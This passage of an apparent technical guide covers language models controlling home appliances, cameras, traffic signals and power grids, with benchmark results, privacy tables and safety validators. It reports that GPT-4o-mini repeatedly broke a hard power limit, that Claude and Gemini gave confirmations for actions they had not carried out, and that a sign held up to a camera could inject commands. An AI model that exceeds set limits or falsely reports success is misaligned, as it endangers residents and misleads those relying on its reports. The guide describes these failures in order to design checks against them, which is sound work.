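| GPT-4o-mini | $0.0013 | 7.5 s | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | $0.0027 | 9.1 s | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | $0.0035 | 27.6 s | 36% | 50% | 50–67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.0048 | 6.9 s | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.0489 | 20.1 s | 86% | 92% | 100% |

The charger uses 7.4 kW, the washing machine 2.0 kW and the dishwasher 1.8 kW, so the charger has to run alone to stay within the 9 kW limit. GPT-4o-mini broke this limit every time, even when the prompt stated that hard limits took priority over cost. The researchers still selected it for further tests, using a rule that covered success on ordinary days, deadlines, impossible requests and cost, but not the power limit.

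How the model issues commands also affects cost and delay. When the software had to extract commands from ordinary text instead of receiving named tool calls, GPT-4o-mini used five times as many tokens and took 37.2 seconds. Claude often wrote a convincing confirmation without scheduling anything.

An ordinary optimisation program solved each day's schedule in under a second. Over the test week, electricity cost £24.62 with a version of the program that considered only prices, £24.63 with GPT-4o-mini and £51.27 with an off-peak timer. The model saved no more money than the program, but its advantage is that a resident can say "the car must be ready before work" instead of entering numbers. A sensible design would have the model extract the deadline and show it to the resident, then have the program set the schedule.

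More information didn't always help either. Adding a solar forecast saved £0.14 a day in overcast weather but cost £0.15 a day in sunny weather, when grid electricity was sometimes so plentiful that its price was negative.

The study used past prices and simulated appliances. Its 9 kW limit covered only the three appliances the model scheduled, whereas a real main fuse also carries the oven and the heating.

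### Four appliances on a 63 A supply

A 63 A supply at 230 V provides about 14.5 kW. Suppose the model schedules the car to charge at 7.4 kW, which is within the study's limit, while the heat pump is using 4 kW and the water heater 3 kW. If someone then turns on a 3 kW oven, the total is 17.4 kW, or about 76 A, which exceeds the supply's rating.

The main fuse may not blow, because fuses tolerate a modest overload for a long time. Meanwhile, the cables and connections get hotter. Asking the model for a new schedule would be too slow, and the model's input might not include the oven.

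A load manager solves this with a current sensor on the incoming supply and a fixed rule. It leaves a small margin by limiting the total to 60 A, or 13.8 kW:

charger current = 60 A − current used by everything else

The charger accepts any current from 6 to 32 A. Below 6 A, it has to pause.

| What is on | Power without the charger | What the load manager does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 4 kW | Lets the car charge at 7.4 kW | 11.4 kW |
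| Heat pump, water heater and oven | 10 kW | Cuts the charger to 16 A, or 3.7 kW | 13.7 kW |
| The same, plus a 3 kW kettle | 13 kW | Pauses the charger | 13 kW |
| The same, plus a 2 kW washing machine | 15 kW | Also turns off the water heater | 12 kW |

The model's schedule does not affect these results, provided that the model has no access to the 60 A setting. The load manager reduces the charger's power first because nobody notices and the change causes little wear. It does not reduce the oven's power because someone is cooking. If the current sensor fails, the charger should pause because the load manager can no longer determine how much power is left.

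Slowing the charger can mean the car isn't charged on time. Charging for two hours at 3.7 kW instead of 7.4 kW leaves the battery 7.4 kWh short, which takes another hour at full power to make up. The load manager should report the reduction so that the software can plan for the extra hour or warn the driver.

### Minimum on and off times for compressors

Heat pumps, air conditioners and refrigerators contain a compressor, which wears out faster if it starts too often. When the compressor stops, the refrigerant is at high pressure on one side of it and low pressure on the other. Restarting before the pressures equalize strains the motor. Each start also carries some lubricating oil into the pipes, and the compressor has to run for several minutes to bring it back.

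The heat pump's controller should therefore apply two fixed rules:

```
start only if the compressor has been off for at least 5 minutes
stop only if it has been on for at least 10 minutes,
    unless a safety device or the load manager requires it
```

A full cycle then takes at least 15 minutes, so the compressor normally starts no more than four times an hour. It should usually start less often than that. If a switch in the heat pump lasts for 100,000 operations, four starts an hour would wear it out in less than three years, while one an hour would take more than 11.

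A language model can cause frequent compressor starts without choosing an extreme temperature. If it alternates the setpoint between 20 and 21 °C every 15 minutes, the compressor may start every half hour. The tests of ThermoLLM measured energy use and comfort, but not how often its 6,720 setpoints a week would start a real compressor. Software can reduce the number of starts by ignoring changes smaller than 0.5 °C and keeping each new setpoint for an hour unless the room becomes uncomfortable.

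The timers belong in the heat pump, not the hub, because a thermostat or a person at the wall panel can also start the compressor. A smart plug is a poor way to control a heat pump because it can cut the power mid-cycle. After a power cut, the controller may have no record of how long the compressor has been off, so it should wait the full five minutes before starting. A random extra delay of a minute or two also keeps the heat pumps in a block of flats from all starting at once.

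## Protecting camera and occupancy data

A camera gives a model much more information than a thermometer or a current sensor. It can show that a parcel has arrived, a tap is running or someone has fallen. It also records people who have nothing to do with the task, and a model can now turn each recording into text that others can search.

### From the camera to a search result

If the owner of a Google camera has turned on recording, video of a visitor goes to Google's servers, where Gemini can write a description of it. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives the example "Person leaving package on porch". The description can also mention sounds such as screaming or breaking glass. A short version appears in a phone notification, and a Home Brief summarises the day each evening. The owner can later type questions such as "When did the dog walker come by?", one of Google's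 own examples.

Each step creates another record. This table follows the visit through the system, based on Google's help pages and the Home & Nest Privacy Hub that Google publishes:

| Step | What it holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored video | The visit, for a subscription period such as 30 or 60 days | Home members with access to the camera |
| Description and Home Brief | Text about the visit and the day | Adult administrators of the home |
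| Notification | A short description | Anyone who can see the phone's screen |
| Search on a smart display | Matching clips | Household members whose voices the assistant recognises, and others the owner allows |
| History of questions | What people asked the assistant | The account holder, and Google's reviewers for some entries |
| Another company's app | Descriptions and search results | That company, if the owner connects the app |

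The last row is new. Google has opened its descriptions and camera search to outside developers. Google's reviewers don't receive video, audio or identifying details unless the user separately agrees to share them.

The rules differ between steps, which makes mistakes easy. In the app, only adult administrators can search by description, but on a smart display, other household members may be able to search the video history. In its examples, Google deletes the video after 60 days at most, but it keeps questions to the assistant for 18 months by default. It also collects transcripts of the assistant's replies, so an answer about the dog walker could outlast the video by more than a year. The owner can shorten the 18-month period to three months or turn the history off, in which case Google still keeps the activity for up to 24 hours.

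### What changes when the record is text

Suppose a camera records 40 clips a day, each 20 seconds long. Watching a month of them would take six hours and 40 minutes, and few employers would do that to check when a cleaner arrived. A text search takes seconds, so a suspicious employer or a jealous partner could run one every day.

Text is also easy to copy. A year of descriptions from this camera, at 200 characters each, would take up about 3 MB. Someone could email the whole file or give it to another model and ask when the house is usually empty.

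A description may also add a judgement that the video doesn't support. For example, the text might call a man suspicious when the video shows him standing by the gate for a minute. A reader who never opens the clip has no reason to doubt the description.

Names make the text even more revealing. A search for someone in the owner's library of familiar faces returns every event in which the camera detected that face, including events that also show other people. Hiding one's face doesn't always prevent recognition, because the system also uses body size and clothing colour, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*.

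### What motion, door and power data reveal

Sensors and power meters can reveal what residents do even in a home without cameras. If the front door opens at 8:10 and no sensor detects motion until 17:40, the home is probably empty in between. Repeated motion in the bathroom at night may mean someone is ill. A kettle draws 2 to 3 kW for a few minutes, so detailed power readings can show when a resident got up.

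Interpreting such data used to take some technical skill. To test whether a language model removes that barrier, researchers gave GPT-4 a simple prompt that anyone could write and a day of readings from a one-person flat with four motion sensors, four thermometers and a door sensor. GPT-4's account was right for 14 of the 24 hours. It described the night and early morning well, but invented a lunch and a dinner when the kitchen sensors had detected nothing. It also missed the hours when the resident was out, which a burglar would most want to know.

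GPT-4 learned less from the sensors than the 14 hours suggest. Nine of those hours were sleep after midnight and relaxation in the evening, which are safe guesses for most people. When the researchers gave it no data, it still described a believable day. It did worse when asked for a weekly routine. In another flat, however, it correctly found a door left open for more than an hour and a light left on for more than ten hours. GPT-4o, tested later, performed worse than GPT-4.

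Both models are old, and their failures do little to protect residents. A short program can detect an empty home from a door sensor and a lack of motion. Newer methods also avoid asking a chatbot to read raw data. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) converts sensor data and the names of activities into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the activity that most closely matches the data. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent* (2026) turns sensor histories into daily summaries, and a small model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, interprets changes over several days. The results were more consistent and stable than those from the same kind of model without this preparation.

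Commands also reveal what residents are doing. "Dim the bedroom lights" at 10 p.m. suggests that someone is going to bed. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) tested whether an attacker could work out residents' activities from the commands a cloud model receives. Its system, HomeLLaMA, handles what it can locally and mixes the real request with others when it needs help from the cloud. This made the attacks much less successful than against unprotected requests.

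### Collecting and sharing less

An owner should start with what the control system needs to know. A ventilation system needs to know roughly how many people are in a room but not who they are, so a carbon dioxide sensor is enough. The options below start with those that avoid collecting images, because nobody can leak a picture that doesn't exist:

| Choice | What the control system loses | What still leaks |
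|---|---|---|
| Do without the camera | Recognition of parcels, visitors or a person on the floor | Presence, through doors, motion and power use |
| Use a less revealing sensor, such as radar | The ability to tell most people and objects apart | Movement, and sometimes breathing or sleep |
| Process images on the device | The better judgement of the strongest cloud models | Anything the device stores or reports |
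| Send only an event label | Answers to questions that the labels don't cover | The time and type of each event |
| Blur or crop the picture | Some accuracy, and recognition of visitors | Clothing, build, movement and location |
| Shorten retention | Evidence of events that people notice late | Recent recordings and any copies |
| Restrict search | Quick answers for other residents | Everything, to those who still have access |

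Google's Nest Hub display tracks sleep with radar, which produces no recognisable image. It analyses coughs and snores on the device and sends Google only a label for each sound. But a record of the nights when someone coughed is still health information, and the device may attribute a partner's cough to the wrong person.

Filtering pictures on the camera can reduce how many leave the home. A camera that takes one picture every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day. If a program on the camera sends only the 2% that contain a person, the cloud receives about 173. At 50 kB each, the daily upload falls from 432 MB to less than 9 MB.

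Discarding 98% of the frames reduces the privacy risk by less than 98%, because most of the discarded frames showed an empty porch and the remaining 173 show people. The timing of those 173 frames also reveals when people come and go, even to someone who can see only that the camera is sending encrypted data. Sending a label such as "person, 12:04" instead of the frame keeps the pictures at home but doesn't hide the timing.

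This filter also limits what the system can detect. Someone who crosses the porch in two seconds has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame. If the local program fails to recognise people in the dark, the cloud model cannot correct the error.

Blurring has a measurable cost. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, asked four small open models to distinguish fights from normal scenes. Without a filter, the models were right 82–86% of the time. The researchers then blurred people's faces, or replaced their faces or whole bodies with artificial ones:

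| Filter | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Change in false-alarm rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | −1.8 to −5.0 | +2.0 to +10.5 |
| Artificial faces | −1.0 to −4.5 | −5.5 to +7.0 |
| Artificial bodies | −4.0 to −11.3 | −6.5 to +11.0 |

The artificial bodies reduced accuracy the most, which Benschop and colleagues attribute to inconsistencies in the altered video. They ran each test only once, and stronger models may lose less accuracy. Blurring also gives weak protection inside a home, because a blurred figure in a one-person flat is almost certainly the resident.

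Shorter retention limits the damage from a stolen password. At 173 frames a day, someone who stole it would find about 5,190 frames if the system keeps them for 30 days, but 519 if it keeps them for three. With three-day retention, however, a family returning from a two-week holiday would have no footage of a break-in on the second day, so they could choose a longer period before they leave. The owner should also check that deleting a clip deletes its description, since a search might otherwise still find the text.

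### How well models understand home video

For *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,203 home-camera videos from public sources such as YouTube and asked models whether each one showed something abnormal, such as a baby climbing out of a crib or an older person falling. The five commercial models were right 57–71% of the time when given a plain question.

The researchers then divided the task into three steps. The model condensed a long list of normal and abnormal events into short rules, made a first judgement, and reviewed that judgement against the rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 79.05%. A majority vote among three models raised accuracy to 81.63%. The vote was right 91.2% of the time when all three models agreed and 64.0% of the time when they disagreed. A home system could use such disagreements to decide which clips a person should check.

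About 54% of the test videos were abnormal, but very few clips from an ordinary home are. This makes false alarms a much bigger problem than the accuracy suggests. The published figures imply that Claude flagged about 25% of normal videos. Suppose a home records 40 clips a day and one in 200 shows a real problem. At the same error rates, the system would raise almost ten false alarms a day but only one correct alarm every six days, and residents would soon stop checking them. Ordinary clips may be easier to judge than the benchmark's, so the real number of false alarms could be lower.

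Some of the errors came from a lack of context. A dog jumping at a person could be playing with its owner or fending off an intruder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recognising familiar faces might help, so a more accurate system may need more sensitive data.

The models in that study date from 2024. A newer test, described by Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHome*, includes 32 models and 1,118 clips that owners had shared on a forum run by Wyze, a camera maker. It has 2,254 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. These are the results for the best model and the best open-weight model, meaning one that people can download and run themselves:

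| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Notice what changed | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| Identify the type of person, animal or object | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Count people or objects | 66.1% | 46.5% |
| Put events in order | 65.7% | 43.2% |
| Infer someone's intention | 87.2% | 48.1% |
| Choose what the homeowner should do | 89.5% | 55.0% |
| All questions | 81.2% | 57.9% |

The overall score isn't comparable with the 79.05% from SmartHome-Bench, because the tasks differ. Choosing from four answers is also easier than writing a correct description. But Wang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting for each model, so a higher setting might score better. They drafted the questions with Gemini and GPT models, which could favour models from those families, although nine people checked the facts.

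Counting is the most worrying weakness for a control system. A rule that turns down the heating when the last person leaves needs a correct count, and the best model miscounted in about a third of the questions. Motion sensors in the rooms would be a better basis for that rule.

### When a false description operates a device

A wrong description in a daily summary is usually a nuisance. 9to5Google reported that Gemini mistook a leaf blower for a rake and was inconsistent about the colour of a car. It also cited a more serious error found by The Verge, in which Gemini called a shotgun a "garden tool". An owner who relied on the text alone would not have known that the person at the door was armed.

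Such errors can also lead to physical actions, because what a Google camera sees can start an automation. According to 9to5Google's *Google Home can now use what cameras see as automation starters*, owners who have turned on face recognition can set an automation to start when a particular person gets out of a car.

Google warns that its cameras may not always detect faces, people, packages and animals reliably, and that lighting, camera position and weather affect detection. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists locking a door and arming a security system among the possible actions, but not unlocking a door, which is a sensible omission. Some permitted actions can still cause harm. They could lock out a child, turn on a plug that powers a heater, or switch off the garage camera as a burglar arrives.

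Some systems may let a recognised face unlock a door. Suppose the camera checks 20 strangers a day and wrongly accepts one in 1,000. It would then unlock the door for a stranger about once every 50 days, and someone who wanted to get in could keep trying. When the camera recognises a face, the system should ask a resident to check the picture and confirm the command before it unlocks the door. It should also treat any words in the picture as untrusted text, because a visitor could hold up a sign that tells the model to open the door.

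Alarms need different treatment because people could die while the system waits for confirmation. The system can issue an extra warning if a description of the camera image mentions smoke, but it should never cancel a smoke detector's alarm because the image shows no smoke.

### Disputes over faces and access

Google stores face data in different places depending on the camera. Newer Nest models keep it in their internal memory, while older ones store it encrypted in Google's cloud. Onn cameras from Walmart work with Google Home but keep face data in the cloud. An owner who wants local storage therefore has to check the camera model, because compatibility with Google Home doesn't guarantee it.

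Owners can also choose to send video clips to Google for product improvement and AI training, even if the clips show someone else.

Ring, Amazon's camera brand, introduced a similar feature for recognising faces in the United States in December 2025. Senator Edward Markey had urged Amazon to abandon the plan because the cameras would scan visitors and passers-by who had never agreed to it. Ring's Search Party feature looks for lost dogs through many households' outdoor Ring cameras. After Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026, critics warned that a similar system could search for people. Days later, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies camera systems to the police.

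An older case shows why it matters which of a company's own staff can see customers' video. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring had given employees and contractors far too much access to customers' recordings, and that one employee had watched thousands of videos of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Technical limits on access could have stopped that employee where a written policy would not have.

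### People who did not choose the system

When one person accepts Google's terms for Gemini for Home, the acceptance covers "all current and future devices and users in the home". Google asks that person to discuss the terms with everyone else, including children and guests, but a lodger who moves in later may never hear about them.

Google gives some of these people extra protection. It doesn't use an unidentified guest's voice recordings or transcripts to train its models, and it turns off the saved history for younger children. A child under 13 in the United States can't open the library of faces. These rules mainly limit what Google does with speech and what the child can see. The camera can still record the child, and Gemini can describe what the child did.

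Hosts should tell guests about a camera before it records them, either with a notice at the gate or in the invitation. Indoor cameras should be off while guests are staying, and no camera should cover a bedroom or bathroom.

Tenants should control any device inside their home. A landlord who keeps the administrator account could learn when a tenant is away or has someone staying overnight, even from a thermostat with a motion sensor. The landlord should hand over the account when the tenancy starts and reset the devices when it ends.

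Workers are in a weak position to refuse monitoring. A carer may agree to a camera because refusing would mean losing the job. An employer with a real reason to record, such as the safety of a frail parent, should use the camera only for that purpose and not search the footage to time the carer's breaks. In an office, the heating system can use occupancy counts for each floor or group of desks. Readings from a sensor at a single desk amount to an attendance record, so they should go straight to the local controller without being logged.

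Data about **children** remains stored as they grow up, so parents should delete faces and descriptions that are no longer needed. They can also ask a teenager which rooms may be monitored and which alerts are acceptable.

The law supports some of these limits. Illinois generally requires companies to get written consent before collecting face data, and Google doesn't offer familiar face detection on cameras there. European data protection law gives special protection to face data that identifies people. It exempts purely household activities, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that this exemption didn't cover a home camera that also filmed a public street. In 2021, an English county court ruled against a homeowner whose Ring devices could record a neighbour's conversations.

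Google tells owners that they are responsible for following such laws and may need explicit consent from visitors. Consent is hard to get at a front door because a courier who reads a notice beside the doorbell has already appeared on camera, and a parcel company has no practical way to tell each household which couriers have refused. The easiest solution is to turn off face recognition, since the doorbell still works without it.

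### Cloud or local processing

The best argument for cloud processing is that the strongest models run there. In OpenHome, the best closed model beat the best open-weight one by 16.3 percentage points on questions about what a clip showed, and by 37.4 points on questions about intentions, evidence and the right response. Someone who relies on a camera to notice that a parent has fallen may reasonably accept the loss of privacy. Cloud storage also preserves the recording if a burglar steals the camera, and a large provider can employ security staff that a household can't.

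Local processing keeps the pictures away from the provider's employees and anyone who breaks into its servers. It also prevents the provider from later using them for another purpose. Lim and colleagues cite the risk of data breaches and unauthorised access during transmission as a reason to run assistants at home, although their system handles text commands and has no camera. Local models are slower on cheap hardware, but a home doesn't necessarily need a large model. In OpenHome, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 47.8%, about four points below a version 44 times its size.

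Neither score is high enough to trust a model to judge whether a visitor is dangerous. Simpler jobs, such as detecting a car door left open, are more realistic for a local model. A home system could therefore reasonably detect people, parcels and open doors locally, and send a clip to a cloud model only when a resident asks for help with it. A household that needs constant monitoring for falls could make an exception for one room, if the person who lives there agrees.

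Processing data at home doesn't protect residents from one another. Even if a summary of an older person's habits never leaves a Raspberry Pi, a relative can read it and use it to argue that the person should move into care. The older person should be able to see the summary, choose who else can read it and turn summaries off. The computer also needs regular updates and encrypted storage, because without encryption a thief who takes it may get months of recordings.

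## Extending control to streets, power grids and groups of buildings

In a home, the person who asks for a change usually has to live with it, but on a street, a change also affects people who didn't ask for it. For example, if a model gives the main road 20 more seconds of green, everyone on the side road waits 20 seconds longer.

A change to one road or power line can affect other parts of the network. In a simulated case from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), disconnecting one power line pushed the voltage too high at two other points in the network. The language model then had to lower the generators' setpoints to correct the voltages.

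Sharing one model across many homes adds another risk, because the homes can all fail at once. Suppose each of 10,000 homes has a one-in-1,000 chance of a heating mistake on any night, so an average of ten homes go wrong each night. If the mistakes are independent, the number stays close to ten and the grid is unaffected. If the homes share a model that makes the same mistake everywhere, nothing may go wrong for almost three years, and then all 10,000 homes go wrong on the same night.

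### What the model decides at a junction

In traffic engineering, a phase is a group of movements that don't cross each other, such as straight-ahead traffic from the east and west. In *LLMLight*, by Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), a language model chose which of four phases came next, based on the number of vehicles waiting and approaching in each lane. It didn't control the timing, which was fixed at 30 seconds of green, three of yellow and two with every light red.

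Later systems use the language model differently. *CoLLMLight* (2025) has it predict how its options would affect neighbouring junctions before it chooses. In *VLMLight* (2025), a conventional controller handles routine traffic, and language models reason about special cases such as an approaching ambulance. This cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by up to 65% in simulation.

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, keep the model away from the lights altogether, partly because changing phases requires responses in less than a second. One of their conventional controllers chooses the phase with the highest total of:

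c × w

Here w is the queue entering the junction minus the queue on the road beyond it, and c is how fast the lane can clear. The model changes only c. Suppose w is 20 for east–west traffic and 12 for north–south, and c is normally 1, so east–west gets the green. If a crash blocks most of the eastbound road and the model lowers c for east–west to 0.2, the east–west score falls to 4 and north–south goes first. A wrong value of c wastes green time, but it can't create a new combination of lights.

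Fixed code should still limit how long each light lasts. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) applies these limits to every recommendation:

minimum green ≤ green time ≤ maximum green

yellow time = required yellow time

The minimum green time matters most to pedestrians. Someone who walks at one metre a second needs 18 seconds to cross an 18-metre road, so a 15-second green would leave them still in the road when cars start moving. Each road also needs a maximum red time, because a model that always gives the longest queue a green light could leave two cars on a side street waiting indefinitely.

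The conflict monitor, a separate unit in the roadside cabinet, sits below all this and checks the power to the lamps. If conflicting green lights come on together, it switches the junction to flashing lights, whatever the controller commands. The model should have no connection to the monitor.

### What the simulations found

Lai and colleagues compared their system with fixed timing, with Maxpressure (the queue rule above, without a language model) and with controllers that learn by trial and error. These are average times per vehicle in the first simulation for each of two Chinese cities:

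| Controller | Jinan, journey / wait | Hangzhou, journey / wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 482 s / 71 s | 616 s / 74 s |
| Maxpressure | 282 s / 45 s | 325 s / 50 s |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 537 s / 156 s | 463 s / 192 s |
| GPT-4 | 275 s / 47 s | 319 s / 58 s |
| LightGPT, a specially trained 13-billion-parameter model | 274 s / 43 s | 311 s / 39 s |
| Advanced-CoLight, the best trial-and-error controller | 275 s / 49 s | 304 s / 42 s |

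Maxpressure, a one-line rule, achieved most of the improvement over fixed timing. LightGPT shortened journeys by only another 3–4%, and average waits were longer with GPT-4 than with Maxpressure. These models are old, but the best controllers performed similarly, which suggests that a newer model would improve little on them in ordinary traffic.

Newer studies report larger gains. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025), in which a second model corrects the first, reports 20% shorter journeys across simulations of 224 junctions. But systems tend to do best in tests run by the researchers who built them. The final version of *CoLLMLight* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports that its system consistently beat existing methods on four road networks. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of that system on roads it hadn't trained on,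 and journeys were longer than under Maxpressure in four of five simulations.

Language models have a clearer advantage with incidents, because they can read reports that a queue-counting rule can't use. Zou and colleagues took 200 incident descriptions from traffic authorities' records and compared each model's choice with what the traffic managers did. Their small model, Traffic-R1, matched the managers in 85% of cases, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 matched them in 93%. A weakness of the test was that the models had to choose from four signal phases, none of which stopped all traffic. In one description, a car has struck a pedestrian on a crossing, yet the model had to give some traffic a green light.

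### Live junctions

Traffic-R1 also helps run ten connected junctions in a large, unnamed Chinese city. Zou and colleagues write that it "now manages signals" for more than 55,000 drivers a day, but an appendix describes a more limited role. For routine traffic, another program forecasts the next day's flow, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority approve the plan before it runs. The model can adjust signals immediately only during incidents, under expert supervision. The researchers say that safety rules and regulations make fully direct control infeasible.

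A six-week trial alternated weekly between the model and manual control and measured the weekday evening peak. The average queue fell from 34.5 under manual control to 31.3 under the model, or 9.3%, and the operators' daily work fell from more than two hours to about half an hour. Each method ran for only about 15 evenings, and the trial didn't include Maxpressure, a simple rule that might have done as well.

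Shanghai's system is much larger. The police had what they call a "large model" at 360 junctions by the end of 2025 and planned to reach 1,800 by the end of October 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Yang (2026), who covered the announcement for a local newspaper, writes that the model generates signal plans, which now go out in real time instead of after one or two weeks. Neither account explains whether an officer approves each plan.

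The police credit the model with a 12.9% increase in average speed, but the speeds Yang gives, 21.87 and 24.53 km/h, amount to a 12.2% increase. Early on, the model also wrongly treated cars that had stopped for pedestrians as congestion. A system that removed such a delay would work against the people using the crossing.

AI can control equipment in real time without a language model. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks from a list of allowed signal plans. The controller reduced time spent at one busy junction by about 30%.

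### Repairing an overloaded power grid

Power lines heat up when they carry too much current, and if one disconnects, its load moves to others. Fixed code can calculate these effects before an action takes place. In *TwinGridShield* (2026), the language model has no password or key for the equipment, and a command validator tries each proposed action on a copy of the grid's current state before releasing it.

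Deciding what should pass is harder when the grid is already in trouble. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied grids with overloaded lines that needed several actions to recover. Their software simulates each proposed action and admits it only if both of these are true:

- Every line that is overloaded afterwards was already overloaded before.
- No line's overload grows, apart from a small tolerance.

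Suppose lines A and B each start 10 units over their limits. The table compares SiLR with two simpler rules, one that accepts only a fully safe result and one that accepts any fall in the total overload:

| Result of the proposed action | Fully safe only | Lower total | SiLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 19 over, B is 0.1 over | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A and B are safe, but line C is 5 over | Reject | Accept | Reject |
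| A is still 10 over, B is safe | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| From there, A becomes safe too | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The first result, Zhou and colleagues' own example, lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but almost doubles the overload on A. The third is a useful first step, but a rule that accepts only fully safe results rejects it because A is still overloaded. If no single action can fix both lines, that rule blocks every possible first step and the grid stays overloaded.

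Zhou and colleagues tested the rules with Qwen3-14B on a small simulated grid:

| Rule | Recoveries in three selected cases | Recoveries in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 of 21 | Not reported |
| Fully safe only | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Lower total, with the best tolerance tested | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded lines | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| SiLR | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

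The three selected cases exaggerate SiLR's advantage over the total-overload rule, which did much better on the full set than on these three. Forbidding new overloads was enough for most recoveries, and checking each line separately mainly prevents harm. In 120 tests designed to concentrate the overload on one line, the rule against new overloads allowed 11 harmful actions, while SiLR allowed none.

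SiLR's tolerance lets an overload grow by up to 5% at each step, so an overload of 10 could reach 14.8 over the eight steps of a test. Comparing each line with its starting value as well would prevent this compounding.

SiLR's guarantee also depends on the simulation matching the grid, which it did exactly in these tests. The rule has no deadline, so a misled model could keep proposing tiny, harmless changes while the lines overheat. The study reported no successful attacks in 60 attempts, but it didn't count such stalling as a success. Operators therefore need a time limit after which they take over.

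The 24 cases were also ones that a conventional planning program could solve. That program couldn't fully repair another 252 of the 600 starting states. In those states, an operator may have to accept more load on one line to save another, which SiLR would forbid.

The same rule worked in a simulated district of buildings with batteries. It led to recovery in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts, depending on the language model, compared with five for the fully safe rule.

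### Ten thousand water heaters at midnight

Suppose 10,000 homes have assistants that look for cheap electricity, and the price drops at midnight. Each assistant turns on a 3 kW water heater:

10,000 × 3 kW = 30 MW

Every home stays within its own limit, so checks inside the home don't detect a problem. Using different models wouldn't necessarily help, because all five models that Jonah and colleagues tested came close to the cheapest schedule and so would tend to choose the same hours.

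If each heater runs for 90 minutes, a random delay of up to ten minutes makes the load rise more gently, but the load still reaches 30 MW because the first heaters are still running when the last ones start. To lower the peak, the delay has to be long compared with the running time. If the cheap period lasts until 6 a.m., the homes can spread their starts evenly between midnight and 4:30, so that about a third of the heaters run at once.

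A local limit protects the equipment nearest the homes. Suppose each group of 100 homes shares a transformer with 150 kW to spare. A controller at the transformer lets at most 50 heaters run at once and makes the others wait. With random start delays, a group would have about 33 heaters on and would rarely reach the limit, but the limit still works if the delays fail.

| Arrangement | Highest load from the heaters |
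|---|---|
| All start at midnight | 30 MW |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 30 MW |
| Local limits, without random delays | 15 MW |
| Random starts over 4.5 hours | 10 MW |
| The same, but a faulty update removes the delay in 10% of homes | 12 MW |

The last row shows why the provider should stage its updates. It could update 1% of homes, wait for several nights with cheap electricity, then update 10% before the rest. The first 100 homes should be on different transformers, because 100 heaters starting together on one transformer would need twice its spare capacity. The provider also needs to be able to restore the old version, and it should store the random start time in the heater's controller so that a new model can't remove it.

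Tests of single homes can't reveal this problem. *AutoB2G* (2026) simulates groups of buildings together with the grid and records the district's peak load, the voltages and the load on each line. A test should include the return of power after a blackout, when every hot-water tank is cold and all the heaters may start at once.

### Who can stop a shared system

Several organisations may control the same water heater, but each can stop only part of the system:

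| Who | What they can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Their own heater | Everyone else's heaters |
| Assistant's provider | New commands from the model | Heaters already on and rules stored in homes |
| Energy supplier | Its own schedules | Heaters on other schedules |
| Network operator | Power to a whole street | Nothing, so lights and medical equipment fail too |

The network operator will probably notice an overload first, but its only direct remedy is far too drastic. The organisations should therefore agree in advance that the operator can lower the local limit, for example from 50 heaters to 20, over a connection that bypasses the model. If the energy supplier wants more load because electricity is cheap and the network operator wants less, the local controller should apply the lower limit.

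Organisations that share control of a group of buildings have to agree on what "stop" means. Cutting 30 MW of demand in one second can disturb the grid as much as adding it, so a stop could immediately prevent more heaters from starting and turn off the running ones over ten minutes. Any of the organisations should be able to order a stop without the others' agreement. Restarting should need the network operator's consent and happen in stages.

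At a junction, a police officer must be able to take control at the roadside cabinet without calling the company that runs the model. Neighbouring cities need an agreement because a plan that clears a queue at one city's boundary junction may send it into the other city. Each city should be able to return its signals to a stored fixed timetable. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) reports that fixed timing is still the most common method of signal control, so many cities already have such a timetable. Both cities should rehearse the switch during a quiet hour, with the staff who would be on duty at night.

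## Monitoring the running system

A system that passed its tests can stop working months later, and its replies may still indicate success. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that in early September 2026, dozens of people found that asking Gemini on a watch to control their lights, air conditioners or vacuum cleaners had no effect, even though Gemini replied each time that it had done what they asked. The same requests still worked through a phone or a smart speaker, so the devices were probably fine.

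A resident who told the watch to turn off a fan heater could have gone to bed with the heater still running. Detecting such a fault requires records and sensors that don't depend on the assistant's reply.

### Gemini for Home and Alexa+ in use

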